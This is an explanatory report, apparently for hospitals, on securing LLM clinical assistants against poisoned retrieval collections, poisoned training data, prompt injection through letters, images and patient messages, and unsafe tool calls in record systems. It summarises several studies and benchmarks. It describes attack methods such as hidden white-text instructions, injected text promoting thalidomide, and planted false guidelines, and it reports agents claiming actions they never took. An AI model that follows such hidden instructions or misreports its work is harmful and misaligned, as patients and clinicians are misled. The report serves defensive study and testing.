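| Zhang, Zeng and Xin | One per question, from a set of 2,400 | LLMs with no defence | Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3% |
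| Yang and colleagues | 40 image–report pairs, under 1% of the collection | Five, including GPT-5; the result here is for GPT-4o | On yes/no questions about chest X-rays, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 77.9% |

The attack in Lu and colleagues' study succeeded most often in very small collections. For one set of questions, they indexed 115 to 127 genuine passages, so the 100 planted documents made up nearly half of the collection, and the attack succeeded 86% to 91% of the time. In the largest collection, with 9,139 genuine passages, the planted documents made up about 1% and the attack succeeded 61% to 63% of the time. The questions differed too, so size may not explain the whole drop. But *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which tested another attack on samples of different sizes from one collection, also found that success generally declined as the collection grew. A hospital's guideline library may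 hold only a few hundred documents, so it is especially important to control what is added to it.

Zhang, Zeng and Xin's result measures only the last step, how the model answers, because the model always saw the false passage. An LLM wrote the false passages, which included outdated guidelines, confusions between similar diseases and reversed contraindications. Three LLM judges kept those that were subtly wrong, and a blinded medical audit confirmed that 93.9% of the texts they kept were plausible and supported a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 52.4 percentage points from 85.7%, so the model got at least 61% of the questions it had answered correctly wrong once it saw the false passage. The effect might be smaller if the model also saw genuine passages.

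Yang and colleagues' attack had less effect. They altered images so that the search would return them more often, keeping the changes too slight for a clinician to notice, and changed the severity, diagnosis or urgency in the paired reports. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points on one set of chest X-rays and from 37.8% to 36.8% on another. On the first set, it still did better when retrieving from the poisoned collection than with no retrieval (67.4%). Switching retrieval off in response to a suspected attack could therefore produce more wrong answers than the attack.

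The researchers kept their false reports clinically plausible because models tend to reject or correct blatant medical errors, which makes a test with absurd claims too easy. If a hospital tests its assistant with a document that recommends bleach for pneumonia, it will learn little about how the assistant would handle one that gives the wrong interval between two doses.

### The training-data counterpart

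Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated the same kind of attack on training data by putting false medical information into a popular training dataset. Even a small amount produced harmful models, according to a summary from the US government's AHRQ PSNet, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The false text made up 0.001% of the training data, or one million of 100 billion tokens. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful responses rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

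The effect was much smaller than in the retrieval experiments, but every hospital that uses a poisoned model has the same fault, and a buyer can't find it by comparing benchmark scores. Alber and colleagues also tested a filter that checks answers against a structured database of medical knowledge, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful responses. A hospital can use this kind of check on any model's answers, whether a false claim came from training or retrieval. It can also turn search off and ask the questions where a wrong answer would be most dangerous, such as those about anticoagulant doses, to see how the model answers without retrieved documents.

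*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that hidden instructions in retrieved content are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for deployed systems that use retrieval. A hospital also has more control over its document collection than over a model developer's training data.

### Approving documents

In the experiments of Lu and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues, the attacker must be able to add documents. A hospital can prevent most people from doing so by using an approved collection. It keeps a list of accepted sources, lets only a few named staff add documents, and blocks the assistant from searching anywhere else. An outsider would then have to take over one of those staff members' accounts or get a false document into an accepted source. Staff can still add a wrong document by mistake, so a second person should approve each addition.

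Reading a document carefully is a weak test of whether it is genuine. *SilentRetrieval* asked ten people with experience in language research to judge 600 documents. They flagged 56.7% of the documents from the older five-text attack but only 14.7% of those from the new one. These reviewers weren't clinicians, and a cardiologist might do better on a cardiology guideline. But obtaining each document directly from its publisher is a better safeguard for approvers than looking for odd wording.

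The bixonimania case also shows that peer review alone is not a sufficient test for accepting sources. A rule against blogs and preprints would have excluded the four documents that the Gothenburg team planted, but not the *Cureus* paper, which had a single sentence on bixonimania among genuine findings on real patients. For treatment advice, a hospital can restrict the collection further, to current guidelines, official drug information and its own policies.

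As the CORA experiment showed, a narrow collection leaves many questions unanswered. It also delays access to new evidence, because trial results may take years to reach a guideline and a drug safety warning may appear elsewhere first. One compromise is a separate collection of recent papers, which the assistant searches only when the clinician asks for new research. The assistant should label each of these papers in its answer as not reviewed by the hospital. Drug safety alerts from the regulator need a faster route into the main collection.

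### Recording where documents came from

Provenance is the record of where a document came from and what has happened to it since. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends provenance checks on retrieved content. The record for each document in a hospital collection should include at least the following.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Publisher, identifier and web address | Comparing the document with the publisher's copy and matching it to retraction notices |
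| Date of addition and the names of the people who added and approved it | Tracing how a false document got in and what else came the same way |
| Edition, and the edition it replaces | Removing the old edition from search |
| File fingerprint | Detecting changes after approval |
| Date of the next review | Finding documents that nobody has checked recently |

A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software computes from the whole file. If anyone changes a single character, the code changes. The software can recompute the codes every night and remove any document whose code has changed. It should do the same for the passages in the search index, because someone with access to the index could alter a passage without changing the original file.

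Under version control, staff add each new edition of a guideline to the search index and move the old one to an archive that the assistant can't search. If a doctor later asks why the assistant recommended a certain dose in May, the hospital can look up the edition it used. Staff also need to check whether a new guideline replaces all of an older one or only part of it.

When staff find a false document, they remove it, rebuild the index and delete any stored answers that relied on it. If the assistant logs which passages it used for each answer, staff can also search the log for clinicians who received an answer based on the document and contact them, starting with those who may have changed a treatment. Without the log, the hospital couldn't tell which patients the document had affected.

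Provenance controls don't show that a document is true. The fake preprint had a genuine server, a permanent web address, a posting date and an unaltered file, so its provenance record would have looked fine. These controls are better at stopping tampering and outdated editions than at exposing a fraud that the publisher missed. They also take staff time. In a hypothetical library of 600 documents, checking each one for 20 minutes a year would take 200 hours.

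### Following retractions

A retraction feed is a regularly updated list of papers that journals have retracted. Software can compare the list with the identifiers in the collection each day and remove any matching papers. This takes little work once the hospital has recorded the identifiers, and few people would object to removing a retracted paper.

The main weakness of a retraction feed is the delay before a paper is retracted. The second bixonimania preprint stayed up for 23 months before the server withdrew it. The *Cureus* paper was available for 16 months, and the journal acted only after a reporter contacted it. A feed would not have flagged either paper during those months, when the chatbots were already repeating the claim. Hospitals also need to check that a feed covers preprints as well as journal articles.

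A copy downloaded in 2024 won't show that the document was withdrawn in 2026, so an assistant that searches the copy will treat it as current. Matching by identifier catches only copies that have one, so it will miss a PDF that somebody uploaded to the intranet with only the name "eye guidance final".

When a document drops out of the collection, staff should also look for others that rely on it. If the preprint were withdrawn, for example, the sentence citing it in the *Cureus* paper would be in doubt. Software can list the citing papers, but someone has to read them and decide whether the affected claim matters.

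### Comparing sources

An assistant can also compare passages with one another before it answers. In one design, the LLM answers from each passage separately and software combines the results, which prevents a single false passage from dominating the prompt. A simple majority vote fails once most of the passages are false, for example when an attacker has planted three of the five passages that the search returns.

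Agreement between sources also means little when they aren't independent. By the end of 2024, a search for bixonimania could have returned two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article. All five supported the disease's existence, and all traced back to one team's invention. Software that counts agreement should therefore group documents by origin, for example by treating a paper and the source it cites for a claim as one source. Grouping can't reveal a single attacker who writes under several names.

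Other systems compare the passages with what the model learned in training. One of these, Astute RAG, did very well on poisoned passages in Zhang, Zeng and Xin's tests. But it answered only 54.8% correctly on PubMedQA, a set of questions about published research where the retrieved evidence is useful. This is probably because a system that discounts passages that conflict with its training will discount some true ones too.

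False documents are hard to detect from their text alone. If a guideline committee halves the recommended dose of a drug, the new guideline contradicts what the model learned in training, just as a planted document would. Lu and colleagues presented their false documents as updates to established knowledge. The LLM can't tell from the wording which update is real, but the provenance record can show that one came from the committee's website and the other from an unknown account. The software should give the LLM that information or use it to decide which passages the LLM sees.

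### Learned filters

Zhang, Zeng and Xin trained a controller to decide for each question whether to use a supplied passage. The software produces five candidate answers, including one from the model alone, one that relies on the passage and one that tries to reconcile the two. Another LLM rates how trustworthy the passage looks. The controller then keeps the model's own answer unless it estimates with enough confidence that another is better. If the passage is rated trustworthy, the controller instead chooses among the answers based on it, so that the system doesn't rely on outdated knowledge.

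The system averaged 78.9% accuracy across seven sets of questions, three clean and four with false passages or false reasoning, and scored 69.2% on the worst set. InstructRAG, the strongest competitor on average, scored 78.0% and 54.6%. The difference in averages could be due to chance, so the real gain was about 15 percentage points on the worst set. The system had to produce five answers to every question to achieve that gain. Its controller was also trained on the same kinds of false text that appeared in the test, and an attacker may use a different kind.

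Other filters look for signs of an attack before the LLM answers. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that finds the words that most influence the model's answer and raises an alarm if the same words recur across several passages. The researchers tested it against the older attack, with five planted documents per question. At its most sensitive setting, it caught over 90% of attacks with nearly all the models they tried. At a more balanced setting, it caught about 88% on average across three models and raised a false alarm on about 13% of clean searches.

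That false-alarm rate is too high for everyday use. Suppose clinicians ask 10,000 questions and an attacker has poisoned the results for ten of them. The detector would catch about nine of the ten attacks and raise around 1,300 false alarms. It may raise false alarms even more often on medical guidelines, which often agree with one another for good reason. On 17 sets of passages in which at least three genuine documents supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. The sample is small, but the result follows from how the detector works.

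The detector also looks for words that recur across passages, so it would probably miss an attack that uses a single document, like the one Lu and colleagues tested. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a hospital doesn't have if it uses a closed model through a vendor.

Vendors who offer a filter should report how many good documents it removes by mistake, as well as how many false ones it catches. *GuardRAG* (2026) evaluates its filter with four measures that a buyer could ask for: how often an attack still succeeds, the share of poisoned documents removed, the share of good documents removed, and the accuracy of the answers.

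### Testing with false and genuine updates

A hospital can use a copy of its own system to measure how well a filter keeps out false documents and how often it also blocks genuine ones. Testers plant plausible false documents for some questions and, for others, add genuine recent updates that contradict older advice. They ask every question with the filter on and off, and log whether the search returned the document and whether the answer followed it. They should also try to add a false document through each normal route, such as an intranet upload, because the experiments above assume that this step succeeds.

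A filter that blocks planted documents can lose more correct answers than it prevents false ones, because genuine updates are far more common than attacks. In an invented example, a filter cuts the share of planted documents that produce a false answer from 45% to 10%, and the share of genuine updates that reach the answer from 90% to 60%. If 2,000 of every 100,000 questions depend on a recent update and 20 involve a planted document, the filter will prevent seven false answers and lose 600 correct ones. Testers who compare only the percentages may still think the filter worthwhile, since it stops 35 false answers per 100 attacks and loses 30 correct ones per 100 updates.

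The hospital would do better to restrict who can add documents and let documents of verified origin skip the filter. It should still weigh the seven false answers by the harm they could do, because an attacker can choose the drug and the dose.

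## Guarding against instructions hidden in the input

A planted document can mislead an assistant by stating something false. An attacker can also write text that tells the assistant to do something, and the assistant may comply. Suppose a referral letter for the 71-year-old man with the old stomach ulcer contains a line in white type on a white page, telling any software that reads it to leave bleeding out of its summary. The doctor doesn't see the line, but the assistant reads it and may omit the ulcer from its summary. Removing false documents wouldn't prevent this, because everything the letter says about the patient is true.

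### Why an LLM can't reliably separate instructions from data

Databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor could type a command into a website form, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that LLMs have no equivalent fix. Instructions and data reach the model in a single sequence of tokens, and marking which part is data only makes the model less likely to follow instructions hidden there. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, the task may not suit an LLM.

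Medical text makes the separation harder because it is full of genuine instructions. A cardiologist's letter may tell the GP to stop ramipril and repeat a blood test in a week. An assistant that ignored every instruction in the letter would miss advice the GP needs. The assistant has to work out who wrote each instruction and for whom, which the wording alone may not show.

### Routes into a clinical assistant

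| Route | How the text gets in | Who could put it there |
|---|---|---|
| Patient messages | A portal message, questionnaire or uploaded file | The patient, or someone using the patient's account |
| Referral letters and imported notes | Visible text, or text too faint or small to notice | Staff elsewhere, or an intruder in their systems |
| Free-text fields in the record | An entry that the software later copies into a prompt | Anyone with write access or a stolen password |
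| Web pages | A page that the assistant's search returns | Anyone who can publish or edit the page |
| Images | Writing on the image, or data stored in its file | An outside imaging centre, or anyone who handles the file on the way |
| Compromised software | A browser extension that alters messages, or a tool with a changed description | Whoever controls the extension or tool |

Speech is a route as well, since an AI scribe's LLM reads whatever is in the transcript.

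In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on models that read medical images. They gave four 2024 models single images, including scans, skin photographs and microscope slides, from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. In 594 attacks, they added text meant to make the model overlook the cancer, placing it in the prompt, on the image itself or on the image shown just before it.

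| Model | Cancers missed without added text | Cancers missed with added text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint or tiny writing misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as often as large, clear writing. Faint writing had much less effect on the Claude models, perhaps because they couldn't read it. None of these models was fit to read scans unaided even without an attack, but the experiment shows that instructions in an image can mislead a model even when a person looking at the image doesn't notice them. Hospitals often receive images from outside centres, sometimes on unprotected discs.

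*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) tested three other routes in a working application that writes medical reports, using invented patients and five small models. In the original design, part of the prompt passed through the user's browser, where a logged-in user could change it. Attacks by this route succeeded 59% of the time. Building the prompt on the hospital's server closed the route. Instructions placed in the record's free-text fields succeeded in 42% of trials, and instructions in retrieved records succeeded in 31%.

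In an example from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), researchers compromised a tool for ordering tests by adding a false policy to its description. The agent correctly diagnosed haemorrhoids but also ordered expensive tests that the patient didn't need, an error that a reviewer who checked only the diagnosis would have missed.

### The JAMA Network Open study

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025) tested whether added text could make LLMs give patients dangerous advice. In each of 12 scenarios, the added text promoted a treatment, such as red ginseng for diabetes, the opioid oxycodone for a cough, or thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. In some scenarios, the text used the patient's details to make the treatment seem reasonable.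 In the most dangerous ones, it cited invented studies or guidelines.

Each simulated conversation had six steps. The researchers added the text at the third step, when the patient asks about treatment, and checked the model's main recommendation at the fourth and its follow-up advice at the sixth. They ran each of the 12 scenarios three times on each of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), for a total of 108 dialogues with the added text and 108 controls without it.

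The models gave an unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues (94.4%) and in four controls (3.7%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini failed in every injected dialogue, and Claude 3 Haiku failed in 30 of 36. The unsafe advice persisted to the sixth step in 75 injected dialogues (69.4%), but in only 14 of Claude 3 Haiku's 36. The attack doesn't explain all of this persistence. In the opioid scenarios, the models gave inappropriate advice at the sixth step in 18 of 36 injected dialogues and 10 of 36 controls.

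The paper's harm totals don't match its description of the scenarios. It lists four high-harm scenarios and five extremely high-harm ones. With nine injected dialogues per scenario, there should be 36 high-harm dialogues and 45 extremely high-harm ones, but the results report 45 and 36.

The failed attacks show what the figures should be. All six were against Claude 3 Haiku. Three were in the thalidomide scenario, which the paper classes as extremely high harm, and three were in the scenarios about oxycodone for a cough, which it classes as high harm.

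| Harm level | Injected dialogues | Failed attacks | Successes implied | Successes reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 27 | 0 | 27 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| High | 36 | 3 | 33 of 36 (91.7%) | 42 of 45 (93.3%) |
| Extremely high | 45 | 3 | 42 of 45 (93.3%) | 33 of 36 (91.7%) |

The two labels therefore appear to be swapped, and the 91.7% in the paper's summary for extremely high harm should probably be 93.3%. The numbers would be the same if the researchers had moved one scenario between the groups without updating the analysis. Either way, the correction is under two percentage points and doesn't change the conclusion.

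In October 2025, the researchers repeated the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three leading models, using software that altered the patient's first message on its way from the browser. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four. No model recommended it in the control runs. The attack could therefore work on the best models of the time, but five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%.

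The added text was always in the patient's own messages, which an assistant is meant to follow. A model might give less weight to the same text in a letter or web page. An attacker who controls the patient's browser could also rewrite the answer on the screen without manipulating the model. The researchers accessed general-purpose models directly and did not test any deployed medical product, which might have had its own checks. No clinician reviewed the advice. The 94.4% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk in a hospital's assistant, but it is high enough to justify testing one.

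### Obeying an instruction and harming a patient

Testers need to record separately whether the assistant followed a hidden instruction and what could happen to the patient as a result of its response. An assistant that follows an instruction to cite a journal the attacker wants to promote may harm no one. If an assistant notices suspicious text in a message about chest pain and refuses to answer, the attack has failed, but the patient still doesn't get urgent advice.

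*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, February 2026) is a benchmark that focuses on harm. Only 1,226 of its 9,697 items are attacks. The rest are ordinary or ambiguous questions, included partly to show whether a model refuses too much. In 644 attacks the unsafe instruction is in the user's question, and in 582 it is in a retrieved document. Another LLM rates each answer's severity from 0 to 4. A rating of 2 or more counts as a successful attack and 3 or more as clinical harm, so "attack success" also measures severity, not whether the model followed the unsafe instruction. The researchers tested 13 openly available models, and the table gives the results for four of them without any defence.

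| Model | Question: rated 2 or more | Question: rated 3 or more | Document: rated 2 or more | Document: rated 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 64.1% |

Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had the same attack success rate with retrieved documents, but Llama's answers were dangerous far more often. A hospital that compared only attack success rates would see no difference between the two models. The last two rows show that medical training didn't reliably help.

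These percentages imply that each model faced only 67 attacks through questions and 64 through documents, so the rates are imprecise, and Qwen's 1.6% is a single case. The rating LLM also failed to return a readable verdict for 27% of the attacks across all models and defences. The researchers cautiously counted those as harmful, which may have raised the rates considerably. The two routes also used different kinds of medical question, which may explain part of the gap between them.

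### How well newer models resist

Most of these medical experiments used small or old models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, some of them in healthcare. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing this in its final answer. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

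A rate of 0.5% per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

or 92%. The participants had advantages that real attackers seldom have, including a view of the earlier conversation and of the exact action they had to trigger. But a patient can send many portal messages, and an attacker can practise on another copy of the same product.

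Models have improved since. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that fewer than 1% of known attacks from the competition platform still succeed against some recent models. It also found that the same models still fail against teams of AI agents that revise their attacks after each response. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks therefore doesn't show how well a vendor's product would resist new ones.

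### Screening the input

Screening software looks for signs of an attack before the LLM reads the text. Kearns's redesigned application scored each report request by its similarity to 55 example attack phrases, among other signs. This screening never rejected a legitimate report request in the accuracy tests, but it rejected only two of the 20 attacks through free-text fields. The redesign as a whole stopped 43 attacks that had worked before, at most six of them through screening. Attacks got through when they were written as doctors' notes or split up suspicious words. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

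Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, compared seven existing defences. They took 591 medical exam cases and added to each one a passage that argued for a wrong answer. Of the eight kinds of passage they tried, two contained instructions to the model. The other six used persuasion, such as an invented specialist opinion, which makes them closer to planted false documents. PromptGuard 2, a screening tool, stopped every passage that contained instructions and none of the others.

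A hospital can still use screening as a cheap first layer, and should apply it to letters, retrieved records and tool results as well as to users' questions. Software can also compare the text in a file with the text visible on the page and flag any difference. That would catch the white type in the invented referral letter, but not an instruction in visible type.

### Separating trusted from untrusted text

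Developers can put markers around untrusted text, warn the model about it or repeat the real task after it. The results vary by model. In Sakib and colleagues' tests, a warning lowered the attack success rate from 28.7% to 20.1% for one Qwen model but made almost no difference for Llama. Markers didn't help either model. A version of Llama trained to resist injection did only slightly better than the ordinary one, and was less accurate on cases without an attack. In MPIB, when the attack was in retrieved documents, stronger standing instructions cut the rate of severe harm from 7.8% to 1.6% for Qwen-2.5-72B. They raised the rate from 88.1% to 100% for the small medical model MedGemma-4B when the attack was in the question. A hospital should therefore test any such defense on its own model before using it.

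A stricter form of separation gives the untrusted text to one LLM, which returns only a few fixed fields, and never shows the original to the LLM that writes the report. Kearns's redesign did this for retrieved records, and the share of attacks through those records that changed the diagnosis fell from 48% to 20%. The report-writing LLM still read the free-text fields directly, and attacks through those fields succeeded almost as often as before (73.3%, down from 76.7%). Kearns suggests that this difference in design explains the different results, but didn't test it. Separation also loses detail, because a fixed field for "allergies" has no room for a paragraph about how a reaction developed.

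The redesign also restricted the records and tools that each LLM could use, and none of the attacks disclosed a patient's record. An attack needed no extra access to cause a false diagnosis, since writing a diagnosis was the assistant's job.

### Checking clinical claims against the patient's findings

Some experimental systems have several LLM agents discuss a case, in the hope that they will correct one another. Sakib and colleagues found that these discussions didn't reliably stop injections. MDAgents is one such system. With Llama, attacks succeeded against 60.9% of the cases it had answered correctly without an attack, compared with 52.2% for a single model. All the agents read the same record, so one passage could mislead most of them at once.

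Yet models that had followed an added passage usually rejected it when the researchers asked them to judge it against the patient's findings. The researchers used this result to build a defence, published in October 2026, that runs in four steps after the system has answered.

1. A small LLM labels each sentence of the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a judgement, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
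2. A larger LLM decides whether any of the judgements supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, an LLM checks each judgement against the findings and its own medical knowledge.
4. The software removes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again.

The defence reduced attack success to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the system, and changed accuracy on cases without added text by at most 0.4 percentage points. It cost about $2 per 1,000 records.

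That accuracy figure doesn't reflect the defence's main drawback, which is that it can also remove useful judgements, such as those in specialists' letters. The researchers measured this by adding a true note that pointed to the right answer. For MDAgents with Qwen, the note raised accuracy from 89% to 98%, but with the defence on, accuracy was only 93%. On the hardest set of questions, the note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence cut it to 52%. The checker keeps a judgement only if it can confirm it, so it tends to delete expert advice on the questions where the model knows least.

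On the ordinary exam cases, the defence saves about 21 correct answers per 100 attacks and loses about five or six per 100 true notes. On the hardest questions, it saves about 11 and loses 31. Because attacks are rare, a hospital that used this defence on everything would probably lose more correct answers than it saved, as with the filters for planted documents. Showing the doctor the unconfirmed judgement and its source would be safer than deleting the judgement.

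Attackers also succeed more often when they can adapt. An attacking LLM that could revise its text up to five times succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the defence and 54% to 84% without it. The defence also treats every finding as true, so it can't detect a false potassium result. A hospital would have to check the result against the laboratory's own system.

### Checking the output

Fixed rules work well when software can recognise the forbidden output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets hidden in a model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary software, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

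Clinical harm is harder to define in advance. A rule that checks proposed medicines against the patient's pregnancy status would block thalidomide whatever justification the LLM gave, as long as the record showed the pregnancy, but no simple rule would detect that a summary had left out an ulcer. Kearns proposes copying results from trusted software, such as laboratory values, straight into the report after the LLM has finished, then flagging any sentence that disagrees with them. Nobody has yet tested this in the application.

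A second LLM can review the answer, but the same attack may work on it too. When Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of the model check the image for malicious content, successful attacks didn't fall significantly for three of the four models. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining input and output checks with human approval of important actions. These layers help most when they fail for different reasons. For example, a persuasive sentence that misled the model may also get past a clinician reading the final text, but a fixed dose limit would still apply.

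### Testing each route

Testers should work on a copy of the system and place instructions in every source the assistant reads, including scanned letters and tool descriptions. They can start with a harmless instruction, such as one to reorder the headings, to see whether the assistant follows instructions from that source. They should then try instructions that request clinically plausible changes, and have clinicians grade the possible harm. Each case needs an unaltered version for comparison, as in the tests for false entries and planted documents. Some records should also contain genuine advice that a defence might wrongly remove.

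The testers should also be allowed to revise failed attacks. The results should then include the share of attempts that succeeded, the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded, and the number of tries allowed.

Once the assistant is in use, the hospital should log its inputs, outputs and tool calls. David C points out that attackers usually need several tries, so a run of failed or blocked tool calls may be an early sign of an attack. If staff notice this pattern, they can rerun the case without the suspect letter or message and see whether the answer changes.

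## Limiting what an assistant can do in the record system

An assistant that can write to the record system can order a wrong dose as well as suggest one to a doctor. It may do this by mistake or because it followed an instruction hidden in a letter, but either way the LLM has to send a tool call, which the software can refuse. The hospital has to decide which calls to allow, which to check, and which actions to leave to a person.

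### Replacing a patient's potassium

The following example adapts a task from *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a set of 300 tasks that two doctors wrote to test agents in a simulated record system. The agent reads a patient's latest potassium result and orders a supplement if it is low. The dosing instruction is 10 milliequivalents (mEq, a measure of the amount of potassium) by mouth for every 0.1 mmol/L below 3.5:

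dose = 10 mEq × (3.5 − result) / 0.1

Suppose a woman's potassium was 3.1 mmol/L this morning, so the dose is 40 mEq. A real protocol would also consider her kidney function, because failing kidneys can't clear extra potassium. She once reacted to a dye in the hospital's usual potassium tablets.

| Step | Safe call | Unsafe call |
|---|---|---|
| Find the patient | Searches by record number, then confirms the name and date of birth | Uses a number with one wrong digit, which belongs to someone else |
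| Read the latest result | Takes this morning's 3.1 | Takes last week's 2.7, which gives a dose of 80 mEq |
| Check for allergies | Finds the reaction to the dye | Searches with the wrong kind of identifier, gets an empty list and reports "no allergy" |
| Compute the dose | 40 mEq | 40 mg, which is little more than 1% of the dose if the product is potassium chloride |
| Create the order | Sends one order and confirms that the server saved it | Gets no reply, sends the order again and creates two |
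| Book a repeat test | Requests a blood test for tomorrow | Writes "repeat potassium tomorrow" in the note but never requests the test |

Most of these calls look normal, and agents often fail to notice the problem. *Clinical Agents Don’t Care* tested six models on copying diagnosis codes into emergency department records, some of which had mismatched patient details. The agents could write "UNKNOWN" if they were unsure. GPT-4.1 did so in only 17.4% of runs when another patient's details had replaced the whole header of a visit, and in none when one digit of the record number was wrong.

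An empty search result is easy to misread because the server may not report an error. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, warn that one malformed search parameter can silently return nothing. An agent can also wrongly conclude that a record doesn't exist after a successful search. In an example from *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), the agent retrieved 77 prescriptions but looked for famotidine in only one of the places where a drug's name can appear. It wrongly answered that the patient had no famotidine prescription from the last hospital visit.

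Duplicate orders often start with a missing confirmation. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that saves an order but doesn't confirm it in time. One model created 51 duplicates in 60 cases when the software just tried again, but none when the software first checked whether the order was already in the record.

### Longer tasks in PhysicianBench

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, May 2026) tests agents on longer tasks, which take 27 tool calls on average. The 100 tasks come from real cases, across 21 specialties, in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. Of the agent's 14 tools, nine search the record, one saves files, and four create medication orders, test or referral requests, appointments and messages.

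The server carries out the agent's orders, and scripts then check what the record contains. LLMs help grade the reasoning and the notes. Each task has an average of 6.7 checkpoints, and an agent must pass all of them to complete the task. Liu and colleagues ran 12 models three times on each task.

| Model | Average success rate | Succeeded at least once in three runs | Succeeded in all three runs |
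|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, the best open model | 18.7% | 27.9% | 6.0% |

This standard is demanding because an agent that passed 89% of checkpoints would complete only about 46% of tasks if failures at different checkpoints were independent. The paper gives no score for doctors on the same tasks, and developers have released stronger models since May.

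Clinical reasoning accounted for 42.5% of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints, documentation for 28.1%, actions for 19.4% and retrieval for 10.0%. The failed reasoning was usually incomplete rather than wrong; it left out a dose, monitoring plan or warning. In most failed actions, as with the forgotten blood test in the potassium example, the agent described the right action in its note but never created the order.

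One run by Claude Opus 4.6 had all four kinds of failure. The patient's adrenal glands made too little cortisol because of a fault elsewhere in the body's hormone control. The agent misdiagnosed this as a failure of the glands themselves and recommended fludrocortisone, a drug she didn't need that could have raised her blood pressure. It also wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but didn't request one.

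Agents that deal directly with patients make similar mistakes. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that weaker agents sometimes reported actions they had never taken, so a patient might wait for a prescription that nobody had renewed. The best agents asked for confirmation, acted and then checked the result.

Neither MedAgentBench nor PhysicianBench gives agents a dedicated allergy search, so a hospital has to test that step itself.

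### Different orders for the same patient

GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three runs on 28% of tasks and at least once on 57%, so the outcome varied between runs on roughly 29% of tasks. An average score doesn't show this variation. Suppose two assistants each score 80% on 100 tasks. One always fails the same 20 tasks, so the hospital can avoid using it for those, while the other has a one-in-five chance of failing any task, so all its work needs checking. Running each task only once wouldn't distinguish the two assistants.

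A pass-or-fail score also hides what the agent ordered. Leaving out the potassium counts as one failure, and so does ordering ten times too much. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (September 2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues therefore compared the orders themselves. They took 50 tasks from the parts of MedAgentBench that can involve an order and gave them to two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model ran every task with identical inputs five times at a low temperature and five times at a higher one, for 1,000 runs in all.

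| | Qwen, low | Qwen, higher | Llama, low | Llama, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Ordered in some runs but not others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Sent orders to different server addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Different test, drug, dose or recorded value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

In 22 of the 43 tasks in the last column, the benchmark recorded the same failing result for all five runs, although the orders differed.

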